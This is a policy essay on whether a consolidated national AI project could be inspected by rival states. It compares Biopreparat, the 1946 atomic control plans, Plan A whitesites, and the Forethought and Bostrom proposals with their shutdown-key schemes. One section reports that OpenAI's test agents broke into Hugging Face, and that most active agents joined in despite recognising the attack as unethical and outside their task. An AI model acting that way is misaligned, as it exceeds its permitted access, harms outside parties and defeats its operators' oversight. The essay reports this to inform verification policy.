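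Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, which was not part of Biopreparat, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to describe the organisation. He defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. The American and British governments then confronted Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts denied everything and blocked some of the inspection. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

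Sixteen years passed between Biopreparat's creation and Pasechnik's defection. With 30,000 employees, that is about 480,000 person-years of work for one defector. At the same rate, a state AI project with 2,000 employees would have its first defector after about 240 years on average, or 24 years if only a tenth of Biopreparat's staff knew what it was really doing. Both figures are too high because Biopreparat started with fewer than 30,000 employees, and any rate based on a single defector is very unreliable. Soviet staff also had few ways to report, since few could travel abroad and nobody offered them a guarded building to report in. But even a report after two years would come too late to stop a training run that takes months.

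Biopreparat fits the pessimistic view of a state project better than the Manhattan Project does. Like an AI data center, it had a plausible civilian purpose, and no rival domestic laboratory could gain by exposing it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so no official had the job of hearing from witnesses or the power to follow up on their reports.

### Six days at OpenAI

A private company can let outsiders in far more quickly, but on its own terms. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time. OpenAI later invited three outsiders to investigate: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and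 the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, which left out its security, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could not search its systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the visit. It removed, among other things, some context about how the internal model had been trained and used, which a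 compute monitor would want to know.

The investigators tested whether their data was complete. OpenAI had given them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agent that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A treaty inspector could compare job records with network logs in the same way. However, OpenAI had supplied both sets of data, and a dishonest operator could have removed the same agents from each.

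Repeat visits also helped the investigators. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, during which they worked from about 285 selected records. It then invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set, and they substantially revised their report. An inspector whose treaty allowed only one short visit would not have been able to make those revisions.

All of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill and on there being a victim outside the company. Hugging Face ran its own servers, and it locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company. That is hard to prove, but if both companies had been part of one closed state project, the break-in would have been an internal matter and officials could have classified the evidence.

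A law or treaty could give investigators a right of access, so that they don't have to rely on goodwill. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wants AI companies to admit investigators with the powers and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. A legislature could require this of a company. If it required the same of a state project, one part of the government would have to expose another, and a foreign monitor would still need a treaty to get the findings.

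As AI systems take over more of the work, there will be fewer human witnesses, so Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the attack was discouraging, although they had no such training, as far as is publicly known. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board during the main attack joined in. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one model. Copies of a model are much less independent of one another than human employees are, and a government could silence them all at once by retraining the model not to report violations.

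## Other ways to consolidate, from licensed companies to a joint international project

A government can put its country's advanced chips in a few sites that other countries know about, without creating a closed national project. Companies could run the sites under licence, several governments could own them together, or a state project could start with a law that lets inspectors in. The oldest plan for this kind of consolidation was for uranium.

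### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US State Department on how to prevent an atomic arms race, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

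The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended to do with lawful plants. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank, keep track of scientists and probably students, and pry into industrial secrets. Few good engineers would want a job looking for bad faith, and an agency that did nothing else would fall behind the technology.

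Rivalry would make this worse, because a government that suspected another of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. The consultants expected the same trouble whether a government made bomb material itself or controlled private organisations that made it. If they were right, merging private AI developers into a state project would make little difference to inspection, since competition between countries would defeat it either way.

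The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Any other uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. They called such a mine a "red light". Inspectors would still have to find it, but they wouldn't have to prove what anyone meant to do with the uranium.

Countries and companies could keep low-risk activities, such as small research reactors, radioactive tracers for medicine, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without difficult further processing. The Authority would review the line between safe and dangerous work as the science changed. It would also spread its plants across several countries, because it could not defend a plant against the host country. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries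 would still have similar plants on theirs.

### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch took the proposal to the United Nations and made it stricter. The consultants had deliberately avoided discussing enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but Baruch wanted fixed penalties that no country could veto. He also proposed that the United States eliminate its bombs once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build one, as Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

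The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *international control*, the Soviet Union abstained, refusing to give up its veto and objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It then opposed the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had no real chance.

A gentler version of the Baruch Plan might have failed too. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years after the talks, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his.

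Since no country ever tried international ownership, we can learn little from the plan's failure about how well the plan would have exposed cheating. The failure does show why a government that is behind may refuse to open its programme while its rival stays ahead. China could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that required it to reveal its chips while an American project kept training models.

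Governments later tried inspecting nuclear plants that remained under national control, an approach the consultants had ruled out. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration but missed Iraq's secret sites. So the consultants were too pessimistic about checking declared plants but right to worry about undeclared ones.

### What carries over to chips

The "red light" rule could work for chips, because frontier AI projects need them as much as bomb programmes needed uranium. If a treaty required all large groups of AI chips to be in licensed data centers, 20,000 H100e in an unlicensed building would be a violation whatever they were running. Inspectors would still have to enter the building to confirm that the chips were there.

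International ownership would be much harder to arrange for chips than for uranium. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to buy out. Today companies own most of the 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts, and customers depend on them. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the chips alone would cost about $600 billion. The total could be quite different, because many of the chips are older or cheaper and the owners would also want compensation for lost business.

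Chips also have no good equivalent of denatured fuel. The closest is slow cabling between chips, which lets them run finished models but hampers training. Barnard and colleagues thought a country that diverted the denatured fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs, whereas a government that expelled its inspectors could replace the cables much sooner.

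### Licensed companies under Plan A

Plan A, the American-Chinese agreement in *AI 2040*, restricts where chips may be located without putting them under an international owner. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models, but only in licensed data centers called "whitesites", which the other country could audit. Chipmakers could sell only to licensed customers, and existing chips would move to the whitesites. The two governments would also set a limit on how capable new models could be, and raise it together.

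This would give a monitoring state most of the advantages of a state project, namely a list of sites and control over where new chips go. It would also keep rival companies in business, with separate records and staff who could contradict a false declaration. Plan A accepts that a small share of chips might stay hidden, and it needs monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the equipment could be ready in one or two years, and says he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

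The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the monitoring equipment would let governments read almost anything people ask an AI. According to the essay, Plan A reserves at most 100,000 H100e worldwide for consumer services that promise not to store queries, while up to 100 billion H100e could run with no such promise. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of the compute were private.

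The essay also objects that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would see each other's computing, but barely explains how they would decide what to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. If they had failed to agree, either country could have destroyed the other's AI chips, but would have lost its own too. The essay argues that governments sign treaties partly to avoid such contests of strength, and gives the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes as an example.

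The AI Futures Project member answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even without one, research transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic replied that leaders might refuse to sign because the plan would give a rival the power to cripple their economy. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify destroying the chips.

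This objection applies mainly to checking whether declared uses are lawful. Inspectors can count chips and look for hidden sites with only a rule about where chips may be, which Plan A has, but to judge declared uses they also need a clear limit on those uses. Without a procedure for setting that limit, the two governments could disagree about whether a company had committed a violation even if inspectors had established exactly what it had trained.

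### A project owned by several governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project owned by several governments. Forethought's earlier note leaned against a single Western project, but MacAskill tentatively favours an international one. He models it on Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which countries' votes depended largely on how much they invested.

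The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

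Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that limit in about two months.

For the other founders, hosting half of the chips would be a good substitute for inspecting them, because they could control the buildings and the power supply. They would know less about the American half. A shutdown switch would let them stop a data center, but they would need another way to find out when to use it.

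China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept that. If China stayed out, it would have no inspection rights over the project. The note proposes rewarding non-members that have "verifiably" not broken the training limit, but gives no procedure for verifying this.

The voting rules might also let the United States alone decide who had broken the agreement. It would own 52 percent of the project, the other founders 15 percent and countries in good standing 10 percent. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5 percent, just above the two-thirds needed to decide on enforcement. The note's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty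 omits this protection.

### Private companies with foreign shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues for leaving AGI development to private companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. US nationalization would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. He also trusts established property law more than a new institution, and expects a company to be more transparent than a project run by the security services.

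A listed company's accounts could help a monitoring state notice spending on an undeclared data center. But Bostrom suggests that a company worried about regulation could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where it would have to disclose less. He also notes that the US government can restrict what foreign investors in defence companies learn. Owning shares alone would not entitle a foreign government to enter a data center and count the chips.

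Like MacAskill, Bostrom considers placing data centers in several countries and giving foreign governments a way to shut them down. In his version, M governments each hold a digital key, and the data centers run only while at least N of them keep sending signed messages. It therefore takes

M − N + 1

governments to stop the machines. With nine governments and N set at four, six would have to stop sending messages. Bostrom and MacAskill want these arrangements mainly to deter the United States from seizing the project. They would also help with monitoring, because a country that hosted a data center could keep track of the chips arriving there.

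Bostrom is undecided on whether there should be one such company or several. A single company could buy up its competitors with the government's help. It would stay privately owned, but the monitoring state would lose the same rival engineers and separate records as in a state merger. Having several independent operators helps a monitoring state more than private ownership does.

### A state project with a verification laboratory

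*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a centralized project safer, but takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AI development. One proposal is a separate research team that would develop methods for verifying international agreements. The team could work at a Department of Energy national laboratory such as Sandia, which already studies remote sensing and verification.

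The team's staff could have lighter security clearances and collaborate with foreign researchers, because they would work outside the core project and not need its models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a limit on underground nuclear tests. She also wants the government to contract with Nvidia to develop chips with built-in controls, and cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of one type would take about 18 months.

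Such a team could let rivals test monitoring equipment together without seeing each other's models. But it could not require the core project to install the equipment, and it would work for the same government that might want to defeat the equipment. Joint tests would reduce the second problem, since foreign engineers could look for weaknesses themselves.

A treaty could also give inspectors access to the project's internal reports, which they could compare with the declared training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to report on their models at regular intervals and whenever "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms, grows by a set factor. Existing company policies use factors of two, four and six. A rise in effective compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations would trigger six reports if the factor were two, but only two reports if it were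 six.

The proposals differ most in whether a rival government could inspect anything.

| Design | Owner | Sites | Who may inspect | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnard and colleagues | An international authority | Spread across several countries | The authority's international staff | Any national uranium mine, enrichment plant or plutonium reactor |
| Plan A | Existing companies | Licensed data centers, number not fixed | American and Chinese auditors | Chips outside licensed sites, or models above the shared limit |
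| Forethought | Member governments and other investors | Half the compute in the US, half in other founding countries | The project, for members' large training runs; no separate right for outsiders | Training above 10²⁷ operations without approval |
| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide | Some abroad, number not fixed | Regulators where the company operates | Breaking those countries' laws |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The US government, or contractors under its control | Number not fixed | A board and internal auditors | Breaking the project's safety rules, or a future treaty |

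Only the 1946 plan and Plan A give rivals a role in inspection from the start. The other three would need a further agreement before China could check an American project.

### Terms that would make a national project easier to inspect

A government that still wanted a national project could accept four conditions that would make it easier to monitor. Each would cost it something.

A government could declare every site before building it. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to review the designs of power reactors, and perhaps inspect their construction, so that nobody could easily convert them to make bomb material. For example, a reactor would have no space for extra uranium. The government could likewise submit a data center's floor plan, power supply and cabling. Inspectors could then visit the empty halls and install sensors before the site held anything secret. But the government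 would have to let rivals learn its planned capacity a year or more in advance, and might need new approval whenever its engineers changed the design.

It could keep military work at separate sites, so that inspectors in the main halls would see fewer secrets. This would require more chips, because training and military work could no longer share them. Suppose training sometimes needs 700,000 H100e and the armed forces sometimes need 300,000, but together they never need more than 850,000 at once. Separate halls would need a million H100e, 150,000 more than shared halls. At $30,000 each, the extra chips would cost $4.5 billion.

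The state could write inspection rights into the law that creates the project. That law could grant advance consent to visits at all declared sites. The US chemical weapons statute lets the president refuse inspections, and the new law could leave that power out. The government would then be unable to keep inspectors out during a crisis. A rival would probably want the same rights in a treaty, because a later legislature could repeal the law.

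The 1946 plan suggests two further sources of inspection rights. The Authority would have leased fuel to reactor operators on terms that gave its inspectors access. A country that exported chips could attach a similar condition to them, though this would not cover chips the buyer made itself. For suspected sites outside these arrangements, the consultants proposed that the Authority present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the country to admit inspectors. In a dispute over chips, a court would have to act quickly because chips are easy to move.

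Finally, the government could give foreign inspectors access to its chip purchase records. This would probably help most with hidden data centers, because the records would include chips that never reached a declared site. But they would also reveal who supplied the project, how modern its chips were and how fast it planned to grow. A rival could use this to cut off the project's chip supply. An international inspectorate could reduce this risk by reporting only the chips it couldn't account for.

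If the project also owned the chip factories, inspectors would have to check production there as well as purchase records, and the government would have to let them see how well its chip industry worked.
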